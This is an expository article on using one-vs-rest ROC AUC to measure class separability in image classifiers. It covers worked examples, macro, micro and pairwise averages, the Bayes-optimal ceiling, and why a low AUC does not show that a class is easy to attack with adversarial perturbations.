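# Area under the ROC curve as a measure of class separability in image classifiers, and what it cannot say about attacks and safety

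## Scores, ROC curves and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "handwritten 7". The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a classifier's scores separate the members of a class from everything else. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. When there are many classes, an evaluator can compute an AUC for each class against all the others combined, and describe a class with a low AUC as "poorly separated".

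A separate body of research studies adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make a classifier get them wrong, often by changes too small for a human to notice. Whether a poorly separated class is an easy target for such attacks depends on what AUC measures and on what an attack does.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a grey-scale picture of *h* by *w* pixels as *hw* intensities, each between 0 and 1. A colour picture needs three times as many. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with weights learned from labelled examples. It turns the list into one number for each class, called a logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means little until it is compared with the logits of the other classes.

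The softmax function converts logits into scores. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

score of class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z₁*) + … + exp(*zₘ*))

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives softmax scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax scores always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so people usually treat them as probabilities. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a class with a score of 0.67 is correct 67% of the time.

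The classifier labels an image with the class that has the highest score, which is called the argmax decision. The label doesn't depend on how far the highest score is above the others, so scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 lead to the same label as scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The AUC uses the scores themselves, before the argmax.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A classifier that sorts images into cats and dogs can use the cat score alone, with cats as the positives and dogs as the negatives. The system calls an image a cat if its score reaches a threshold chosen by the user. The true positive rate is the share of cats that the system calls cats, and the false positive rate is the share of dogs that it calls cats. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a user who wants to miss fewer cats generally has to accept more dogs being called cats. Each threshold gives one pair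 of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these pairs on a graph, with false positives on the horizontal axis and true positives on the vertical one. Its name dates from the Second World War, when radar engineers developed it for detecting enemy objects.

Let three cats have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three dogs scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. As the threshold falls, the system accepts the images one by one:

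| Threshold | Image newly accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | cat | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | dog | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | cat | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | cat | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | dog | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | dog | 1 | 1 |

With two classes, the scores sum to 1, so picking the class with the higher score (argmax) is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the system finds two of the three cats and mistakes one dog in three for a cat. These results give one point on the ROC curve, while the AUC summarizes the whole curve.

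The curve rises by 1/3 each time the threshold passes a cat and moves right by 1/3 each time it passes a dog. Each move to the right adds a column of area 1/3 wide, and its height is the share of cats that scored higher than that dog. The height is 1/3 for the dog at 0.8 and 1 for each of the other two dogs, so the total area is 1/3 × (1/3 + 1 + 1) = 7/9, or about 0.778.

The same AUC can be computed without drawing the curve, as the fraction of cat-dog pairs in which the cat has the higher score. Three cats and three dogs make nine pairs. The cat at 0.9 outscores all three dogs, and the cats at 0.7 and 0.4 each outscore two and lose to the dog at 0.8, so the AUC is 7/9. A tie counts as half a pair. If the weakest cat had scored 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with one dog, and the AUC would have been 6.5/9, or 0.722.

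Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, show that the agreement holds in general, with the area equal to the probability that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative. If *f* is the density of the positives' scores and *G*(*u*) is the chance that a negative scores below *u*, both the area and the probability equal the integral of *G*(*u*)*f*(*u*). For large test sets, they also give a shortcut, which is to rank all the scores from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the *n₁* positives, subtract *n₁*(*n₁* + 1)/2, and divide by the number of pairs. The three cats have ranks 3, 4 and 6, which sum to 13. Subtracting 6 leaves 7, and dividing by the nine pairs gives 7/9 again. The count of 7 is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, which is used to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point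 Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits the link between *U* and the AUC to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil.

An AUC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. An AUC of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative half the time, as expected if the scores were random. An AUC of 0 means that every negative scores higher than every positive, so swapping the classifier's two labels would make it perfect.

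For values in between, Hand and Till work out the case where the scores, after a suitable rescaling, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, with centres *μ* standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(*μ*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98.

They call the AUC "an overall measure of how well separated are the estimated distributions" of the two classes' scores, and a low AUC means poor separation in this sense. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores in the example leaves it at 7/9, although a threshold of 0.5 then accepts no image. The AUC also depends on which images are scored, normally a test set of ordinary, unaltered pictures. In what follows, separability means how well scores or features (the intermediate numbers inside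 the network) tell classes apart on such images.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the classifier err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy, even when a human would take the two for the same picture. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker manipulates the inputs to the trained model and does not interfere with its training. Researchers had described such attacks on spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

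Any definition of an adversarial example has to limit how the attacker may change the image. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for classifiers built to resist attack, therefore say that a perturbation *δ* of an image *x* with true class *y* succeeds if the argmax decision on *x* + *δ* is not *y* and *δ* belongs to a set of allowed changes. The set should be small enough that no allowed change alters the true class of the image.

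The usual way to fix the set is a perturbation budget, written *ε*, which caps the size of the change in some norm. Two norms dominate work on images:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Under an L∞ budget the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than *ε*.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

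On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, RobustBench allows an L∞ change of up to 8/255 or an L2 change of up to 0.5. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, the L∞ budget is 4/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels.

The two budgets for CIFAR-10 allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on a single value can move it by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits. A claim that a class is "easy to attack" therefore means little without the norm and the size of *ε*. Neither norm closely matches human vision,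 and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can typically only submit images and read the outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the network's architecture but not its weights. The white-box assumption is strong, and NIST explains that its main purpose is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers are still a threat. Some recent methods need fewer than a thousand queries, and an attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one.

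Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image receives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must move the image from its true class, the source class, to a particular wrong class, the target class. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report their targeted attacks for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. For a single class, difficulty can also depend on direction. Images of cats may be easy to turn into something else while other images are hard to turn into cats, or the reverse. "Attackability" here covers both how easily images can be pushed out of a class and how easily they can be pushed into it, under a stated attacker and budget.

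### Testing a model with projected gradient descent

Researchers test how well a classifier withstands attacks by attacking it themselves. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method then shifts every value by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step.

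Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step carries it outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to its approach to robustness. Testers usually repeat the run from several random starting points, and if any run ends in a wrong label, they have found an adversarial example.

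*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Results are usually summarised as robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on that image, since a better attack might have worked, so Croce and colleagues treat measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true value. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, two of which are refined versions of PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still names AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The choice of attack can noticeably change the result. One ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has an accuracy of 69.6% on unaltered images, 48.4% under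 PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### From a low AUC to an easy target

The inference at issue is that a class with a low AUC is poorly separated and therefore easy to attack.

A low AUC implies poor separation almost by definition, provided that "separation" refers to scores on ordinary images. The inference from poor separation to easy attack is disputed. It extends a result about ordinary images to images that an attacker has chosen, and the AUC does not measure how the classifier scores those.

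There is some evidence that class separability is related to adversarial vulnerability. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses distances between classes to predict which target classes an attack is likely to reach, and the method finds a pattern on CIFAR-10, where the features of some classes overlap. But Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, start by observing that image classes seem "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere", because a classifier can sort ordinary pictures very well even though a tiny change to any of them can move it into another class. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) goes further and argues that a gap between classes can hide how susceptible they are to attack.

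In these works, "separation" mostly refers to distances between features or between images, whereas an AUC depends only on the order of scores. Evidence about distances may well be relevant to a class with a low AUC, but the AUC alone does not establish that connection.

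## How one-vs-rest AUC is computed, and the case for using it

An AUC compares positives with negatives, so a ten-class classifier's test images must first be divided into those two groups. One-vs-rest does this once for each class, treating images of that class as positives and all other images as negatives. This gives ten AUCs, one per class.

### The algorithm

The evaluator starts with a trained classifier and a labelled test set. Running every test image through the classifier once gives a table with a row for each image and a column of scores for each class. Then, for each class in turn, the evaluator does the following:

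1. Relabel the test set, so that images of this class are positives and all other images are negatives.
2. Take this class's column of scores and ignore the other columns.
3. Rank all the images by that score.
4. Compute the AUC by counting pairs, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to evaluation measures, writes the last step as a formula:

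AUC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(*sᵢ* > *sⱼ*) + ½ · 1(*sᵢ* = *sⱼ*) ]

Here *i* indexes the positives and *j* the negatives, *s* is the score, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Computing one-vs-rest AUC does not involve retraining the classifier. "One-vs-rest" is also the name of a training method, in which an engineer fits a separate two-class model for each class. *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, warns readers not to confuse the two. One-vs-rest evaluation works for any model that gives each class a score, however the engineer trained it. An ordinary softmax network, which learned all its classes together, has a one-vs-rest AUC for "cat" even though nobody trained it specifically to tell cats from everything else.

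### Six images, three classes

Suppose a classifier gives these scores to two images from each of three classes:

| Image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Argmax decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B (wrong) |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | B |
| B2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | A (wrong) |
| C1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | C |
| C2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | C |

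For class A, the positives score 0.70 and 0.40 in the first column, and the negatives score 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.20. Two positives and four negatives make eight pairs. A1 scores higher than all four negatives, and A2 scores higher than three but lower than B2. The positive scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

For class B, the positives B1 and B2 score 0.60 and 0.35 in the second column. B1 scores higher than all four negatives, and B2 scores higher than all of them except A2. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore ranked correctly, and the AUC is again 0.875. For class C, the lower positive scores 0.50 and the highest negative scores 0.20, so every pair is ranked correctly and the AUC is 1.

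The argmax decision is right for four of the six images, an accuracy of 67%. Both mistakes, on A2 and B2, are confusions between A and B, and these two images also form the misranked pair in both columns. The AUCs are still much higher than the accuracy because one misranked pair lowers a class's AUC by only 0.125.

With so few images, the estimate is very coarse. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error and apply it to one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. So even with more than 50 images in each class, the true value could easily be several hundredths higher or lower. A one-vs-rest comparison usually has plenty of negatives but few positives.

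### Macro, weighted and micro averages

Evaluators often combine the per-class values into one number. The macro average is their unweighted mean, which for the six images is (0.875 + 0.875 + 1)/3, or 0.917. It gives a class of ten images the same weight as a class of ten thousand. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer analysis, uses the macro average to keep the larger classes from dominating the result.

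A weighted average weights each class's AUC by the class's frequency in the data. *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking* (Provost and Domingos, 2003) uses this version, taking each class as the reference class in turn. For the six images, the weighted and macro averages agree because the classes are equally large.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the weighted average minus the macro average equals the covariance between class size and class AUC, divided by the mean class size. For example, if three classes have 100, 100 and 10 images and AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65, the macro average is 0.85. The covariance is 6 and the mean class size is 70, so the weighted average is 0.85 + 6/70, or about 0.936. A weighted average well above the macro average therefore means that the classifier does worse on its small classes.

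To compute the micro average, scikit-learn puts all the columns end to end and treats every score as a separate case. A score is positive if it belongs to the image's true class and negative otherwise. The six images have 18 scores, 6 positive and 12 negative, which make 72 positive-negative pairs. The positive score is higher in 67 pairs and tied in one, where C2's score for C and A2's score for B are both 0.50. Counting the tie as half, the micro average is 67.5/72, or 0.9375.

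Only 24 of those 72 pairs compare two scores for the same class. The other 48 compare scores for different classes, which no per-class AUC does, so the micro average is not an average of the per-class AUCs. It also depends on whether the columns share a common scale. Halving every score for class C leaves each one-vs-rest AUC and the macro average unchanged, but lowers the micro average from 0.9375 to 62/72, or 0.861.

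Authors use "micro" for different averages, so a published "micro AUC" is hard to interpret without its formula. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* uses the word for the size-weighted average, which differs from the pooled one. Advice on when to use micro-averaging is also unsettled. The scikit-learn documentation describes it as preferable when the classes are highly imbalanced, but the same page cautions that the majority class can dominate the result.

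### Hand and Till's pairwise measure

Hand and Till avoid pooling the other classes. For each pair of classes, they set aside all images of other classes and compute an AUC on what remains. There are two ways to do this, since the evaluator can rank the images by the score for either class. With only two classes in the whole problem the two rankings give the same AUC, because the scores sum to 1. With three or more they usually differ, and Hand and Till take the mean of the two. Their overall measure, *M*, is the average of these means over all pairs of classes:

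*M* = 2 / (*c*(*c* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *j*)

where *c* is the number of classes, *A*(*i*, *j*) is the mean pairwise AUC for classes *i* and *j*, and the sum covers each pair once.

The six images give four pairs of an A image and a B image. The A image has the higher score for A in three of them, all except the pair A2 and B2. The B image has the higher score for B in three of the four as well, so *A*(A, B) is 0.75. The classifier separates A from C and B from C perfectly, so *M* is (0.75 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.917.

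Random scores give an expected *M* of 0.5 for any number of classes, while random guessing among *c* equally large classes gives an accuracy of 1/*c*. But values of *M* from problems with different numbers of classes aren't directly comparable. Hand and Till analyse classes whose scores form equally wide bell curves with evenly spaced centres along a line. If neighbouring centres are one standard deviation apart, their formulas give an *M* of 0.76 for two classes and 0.88 for five, while the best possible accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Neighbouring classes are equally hard to tell apart in both cases, but with five classes *M* also averages over many pairs that are farther apart and easier to separate.

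They also ranked three kinds of classifier by *M* and by accuracy on eight data sets with two to ten classes. The two rankings differed on four of the data sets.

### What the "rest" consists of

For the six images, *M* equals the macro average of the one-vs-rest AUCs because a one-vs-rest AUC is an average of pairwise AUCs.

Let the test set contain *n* images of class A and *nⱼ* images of each other class *j*. Let *aⱼ* be the pairwise AUC of A against *j*, with images ranked by the score for A. There are *n* × *nⱼ* pairs between A and class *j*, and A wins *n* × *nⱼ* × *aⱼ* of them, counting ties as half. Adding up the wins over all the other classes and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

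one-vs-rest AUC of A = Σ *nⱼaⱼ* / Σ *nⱼ*

The *n* cancels, leaving the average of A's pairwise AUCs, each weighted by the other class's share of the rest. In the example, B and C each make up half of the rest, so A's one-vs-rest AUC is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, as before.

scikit-learn's manual has a case with real data. It trains a classifier to tell three species of iris apart, after adding random features to make the task harder. The species *virginica* has an AUC of 0.64 against *versicolor* and 0.90 against *setosa*. Its one-vs-rest AUC is 0.77, halfway between, as it should be with equally large classes.

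With more classes, one bad pair has less effect on the one-vs-rest AUC. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and the classifier separates A perfectly from eight of the others but has a pairwise AUC of 0.6 against the ninth, a lookalike. The one-vs-rest AUC of A is (8 + 0.6)/9, or 0.956. If the test set changes so that the lookalike makes up half of the rest, the AUC falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8, even though the same classifier separates A from each other class just as well as before.

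The formula also sets a lower bound on each pairwise AUC. With *K* equally large classes and a one-vs-rest AUC of *a*, the bound is 1 − (*K* − 1)(1 − *a*). For ten classes and a one-vs-rest AUC of 0.956, it is about 0.6. For a thousand classes and a one-vs-rest AUC of 0.999, it is only 0.001, so images from one other class could still almost always score higher than images of the true class.

*Learning with Multiclass AUC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves the same decomposition. The macro average and *M* are therefore equal when the classes are equally large, and if either measure is 1, so is the other. For unequal classes, the paper argues that *M* is the better measure and gives an example with three classes that make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the data. Classifier *a* has a pairwise AUC of 0.5 between the first class and the third, ranked by the score for the first class, and is otherwise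 perfect. Classifier *b* is perfect except for a pairwise AUC of 0.8 between the first class and the second.

| Measure | Classifier *a* | Classifier *b* |
|---|---|---|
| One-vs-rest AUC of the first class | 0.950 | 0.820 |
| Macro average of one-vs-rest AUCs | 0.983 | 0.940 |
| Hand and Till's *M* | 0.917 | 0.967 |

The paper prints 0.933 for classifier *b*'s macro average, but its formula gives 0.940. The macro average still favours classifier *a*, because the class *a* cannot recognise is only a tenth of the rest, while *M* favours *b*. Yang and colleagues call *b* the obviously better choice, which is fair if confusing the first class with the rare third class matters as much as confusing it with the second. A user who expects the same 50/45/5 mix in practice and minds every false alarm equally might reasonably prefer *a*.

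Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, raise three objections to one-vs-rest evaluation. One, for which they cite Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis, is that comparing one class with all the others creates a severe imbalance that may bias the curve. The algebra above gives little support to this objection for the AUC. The number of positives cancels out, so having few of them makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. They also object that pooling the negatives hides how well the model separates particular pairs of classes. This follows directly from the decomposition, and reporting the pairwise values as well addresses it. Their last objection is that the best threshold may differ between classes, which makes it hard to choose a coherent set of thresholds for the whole classifier. This is a problem when turning scores into decisions, but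 it does not affect the AUC, which uses no threshold.

### Rescaled scores, logits and softmax

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing function to all of them leaves it unchanged. Statisticians call this invariance under monotone transformations. Hand and Till count it among the attractions of the AUC because it lets an evaluator use scores that are not probabilities. Provost and Domingos give the example of a model that reports the square of each correct probability, and so ranks the cases correctly even though its probabilities are wrong.

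Softmax does not satisfy the rule, which requires the same function for every image. An image's softmax score for a class depends on the logits of all the classes, so two images with the same logit for "cat" can have very different cat scores.

Suppose a two-class problem has one positive image, with logits of 2 for the positive class and 2.5 for the other, and one negative image, with logits of 1.5 and −1. The positive image has the higher logit for the positive class, so the AUC computed from logits is 1. The softmax scores for that class are 0.38 for the positive image and 0.92 for the negative one, which reverses the ranking and gives an AUC of 0.

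The algebra shows where the difference comes from. An image's softmax score for class *i* rises and falls with

*zᵢ* − log Σ exp(*zⱼ*), summed over the other classes *j*

The first term is the logit. The second measures how strongly the network favours the other classes, and it varies from image to image. Only a ranking by softmax takes this second term into account. Both scores give the same argmax decision for every image, so you can't tell from the accuracy which one an evaluator used. A one-vs-rest AUC is therefore fully specified only if the author says which score it ranks by.

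Adjusting the logits before softmax can also change the AUC. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all logits by the same constant, which never changes the predicted label. With three classes it can change how images rank by softmax score, although with two it can't, because the score then depends only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose one image has logits (1, 1, −5) and another has (1, 0.2, 0.2). Their softmax scores for the first class are 0.499 and 0.527, so the second image ranks higher. Halving all the logits changes the scores to 0.488 and 0.427, so the first image ranks higher.

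### The case for the per-class value

People usually argue for the AUC by pointing out that it needs no threshold. To choose a threshold sensibly, a user has to know how serious each kind of mistake is. Hand and Till argue that this is hard to determine even with two classes. With ten classes there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, and they think it is usually impossible to give realistic weights to them all. Plain accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, which they say is hardly ever true. The AUC needs no such weights because it compares the two groups' scores directly, though a safety decision may still need them.

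Hand and Till also relate the AUC to the share of correct decisions. Suppose a user sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. If positives and negatives are equally common, the expected share of correct decisions is 0.25 + 0.5 × AUC. An AUC of 0.5 gives 50% correct, and an AUC of 1 gives only 75%, because some of the randomly chosen thresholds are badly placed. In this sense, the AUC describes a classifier's average performance over many thresholds, including a majority that users would not choose.

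Another argument for AUC is that accuracy can be misleading when a class is rare. Yang and colleagues cite a set of credit card transactions in which 0.172% are fraudulent. A program that calls every transaction legitimate is right more than 99.8% of the time but catches no fraud. If it gives every transaction the same score, all the pairs are ties and its AUC is 0.5. One-vs-rest evaluation normally has a milder form of this problem, because the other classes together outnumber the class being tested. With ten equally large classes, a program that never answers "cat" is 90% accurate at deciding whether an image is a cat.

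A one-vs-rest AUC doesn't depend on how common the positive class is, but it does depend on the mix of classes among the negatives. If the test set in the six-image example contained ten copies of each A image, the one-vs-rest AUC of A would still be 0.875, but that of B would fall to 0.773, because A, the class that B gets confused with, would now make up 20 of B's 22 negatives. Pairwise AUCs and *M* don't depend on how common any of the classes are.

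The AUC also needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil stress this because many radiologists distrusted ROC methods that assumed bell curves. They describe the area as how often a reader, shown one scan from a diseased patient and one from a healthy patient, would pick the diseased patient's scan as more suspicious. Similarly, an image classifier's one-vs-rest AUC for "cat" is how often it gives a random cat image a higher "cat" score than a random non-cat image from the test set.

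Some applications use the ranking itself. Provost and Domingos mention fraud investigators, who need to know which accounts to examine first, and news filters, which put the stories most likely to be relevant at the top. They also show that a model can get better at ranking without getting better at classifying. They studied decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves and score each case by the share of positives among the training examples in its leaf. A leaf with 5 positives out of 5 scores 1.0 and ranks above a leaf with 90 out of 100, even though five examples are little evidence.

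The Laplace correction deals with this by adding one imaginary example of each class to every leaf. With two classes, the scores become 6/7 (0.86) and 91/102 (0.89), so the larger leaf now ranks higher. The correction never changes which class is most common in a leaf, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same. The AUC rose on 21 of the 25 data sets that Provost and Domingos tested and fell on two, and accuracy alone would have shown none of these changes. Another technique, which averages the scores of many trees, raised the AUC by 7.3% on average and accuracy by only 2.8%.

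Finally, one-vs-rest AUC gives each class its own value, which helps show which classes the classifier handles badly, something an overall accuracy of 95% doesn't reveal. *GANet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognising plant diseases from photographs, uses one-vs-rest ROC curves for its 38 classes. The paper describes the curves as showing "the separability of classes across all possible thresholds" and cites the method's simplicity and what it reveals about each class as strengths, but notes that it can be sensitive to class imbalance.

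scikit-learn recommends pairwise comparison instead for users who care mainly about one class or a few. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. With 38 classes there are 38 one-vs-rest values but 703 pairs, and with ImageNet's thousand classes there are 499,500. An evaluator can use the short list to find classes with low values and then look up the pairwise AUCs for those classes alone, which takes no retraining because all the scores are already in the table. What a low value says about its causes depends on more than the list.

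### The search for a single multiclass AUC

Researchers have not agreed on a single multiclass version of the AUC. Jurman and Furlanello (2010), in *A unifying view for performance measures in multi-class prediction*, noted that the AUC does not extend automatically beyond two classes. Giudici and colleagues still found no universally accepted version in 2025. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Allocation and Volume Under Surface*, describe a "lack of principled criteria for evaluating multi-class classifiers".

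One long-standing candidate for a multi-class AUC replaces the area under a curve with the volume under a surface (VUS). Its simplest form applies to classes with a natural order. *Advanced biomarker analysis for early Alzheimer's detection* (2025) sorts people into three groups by a single measurement, using two cut-offs. Each pair of cut-offs gives a true positive rate for each group, and the rates for all possible pairs form a surface. The volume under it is the chance that three people, one drawn at random from each group, have measurements in the correct order. Three people can be ordered in six ways, so a useless measurement gives a VUS of 1/6.

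Image classes such as cat, truck and frog have no natural order, and Feng and colleagues know of no earlier work on what the volume under the ROC surface means for unordered classes. They set a minimum true positive rate for every class but one and find the highest true positive rate achievable for the remaining class. The results for all possible minimums form the surface. They derive a formula for the volume under it and a method for estimating that volume from data.

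Their volume describes the best decision rule that the available features allow, so it measures how informative the features are rather than how well a particular classifier ranks images. Its value for useless features also falls quickly as the number of classes grows. By their formula, that value is 1/*K*! for *K* classes, which is 1/2 for two classes, 1/6 for three and less than one in three million for ten. The volume has also been slow to compute. The best general method that Yang and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as the number of images raised to half the number of classes, which is the fifth power for ten classes.

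Giudici and colleagues keep the one-vs-rest curves but combine them with different weights. The weights come from a multidimensional version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. The method rescales the classifier's predicted probabilities for all classes and removes the correlations between them. Each class's weight is its mean transformed prediction divided by the sum of these means across classes. In a test on the credit ratings of 1,803 small and medium-sized companies, which fell into nine classes, one model's weights ranged from 0.013 to 0.21, whereas a macro average would give each class about 0.11.

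The choice of average changed which model came out on top:

| Model (credit ratings) | Gini-weighted AUC | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Bagging | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Giudici and colleagues describe their measure as more conservative and see its wider spread as an advantage for high-stakes decisions. But a wider spread does not by itself make a measure better, and the new values are hard to interpret. Their baseline for random guessing is 1/9, whereas random scores give each one-vs-rest AUC an expected value of 0.5. Bagging gets 0.44 on the new measure, which would be worse than chance on the usual scale, even though its average AUC across the nine classes is 0.83.

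These disagreements are about how to reduce many classes to one number. They don't affect the one-vs-rest AUC of a single class, which is an ordinary two-class AUC, defined and interpreted as in Hanley and McNeil's paper. But its negatives are a mixture of all the other classes, so a reader needs to know what the mixture contains before comparing the AUCs of two classes, or of the same class on two test sets.

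## What a low per-class AUC does and does not say

If a classifier has a one-vs-rest AUC of 0.70 for "cat", cats may be hard to tell from the other classes in these pictures, or the model may rank cat pictures badly when a better one would separate them easily. We can't tell which from the AUC alone, so we can't tell whether a better model would help.

### The best possible ranking

The highest AUC any scoring rule could reach on the same task connects the two readings. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that the best rule ranks images by the true probability that each belongs to the class, *η*(*x*).

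The proof compares images two at a time. For images *x* and *x*′, the chance that *x* is positive and *x*′ is negative is *η*(*x*)(1 − *η*(*x*′)), and the chance of the reverse is *η*(*x*′)(1 − *η*(*x*)). The first is larger exactly when *η*(*x*) > *η*(*x*′). Ranking the image with the higher *η* first is therefore the best choice for every pair, so no rule can achieve a higher AUC.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, derive the same optimum from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). By that lemma, ranking images by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common an image is among positives than among negatives, gives the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate. The likelihood ratio increases with *η*(*x*), so ranking by either one puts the images in the same order.

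Apart from sampling error, a model's AUC is a lower bound on how separable the classes are. If one model reaches 0.98, the images contain enough information to separate the class at least that well. We can conclude much less from a low AUC. An untrained network could easily have an AUC near 0.5 for cats against trucks, even though the two are easy to tell apart.

Chen and Lei measure how far apart two distributions are by subtracting 0.5 from the best possible AUC. The result lies between a quarter and a half of the total absolute difference between the two densities. If the best possible AUC is 0.75, the densities share between half and three quarters of their area. If 0.75 is only what one model achieves, the best possible AUC may be higher, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to three quarters.

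Hossain, Shahal and colleagues (2025), in *RGC*, trained six networks to sort the same 2,060 images of radio galaxies into four classes. The networks' overall AUCs ranged from 0.88 for a vision transformer to 0.95 for a convolutional network called ConvNeXT. Anyone who had tried only the transformer would have underestimated how separable the classes are, and a seventh network might score higher than 0.95.

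### Estimating the ceiling

If several people label each image, the share who answer "cat" is a rough estimate of *η*(*x*), and an evaluator can use these shares to estimate the best possible AUC without training a model. Suppose cats and non-cats are equally common, and that half of the images have a probability of 0.8 of being a cat and the other half 0.2. Then 80% of the cats and 20% of the non-cats are in the 0.8 half. Ranked by this probability, a random cat is above a random non-cat in 64% of pairs and tied in 32%. Ties count as half, so the best possible AUC is 0.80, and a model that scores 0.79 has almost no room to improve its AUC on this task.

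Annotators' votes can be systematically too cautious or too confident. Ushio and colleagues correct for this by fitting a rising curve from the vote shares to the labels in the data set, which works if the votes put the images in the right order. In a simulation with 10,000 points and a known optimum, the corrected estimates were close to it, while the uncorrected ones were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

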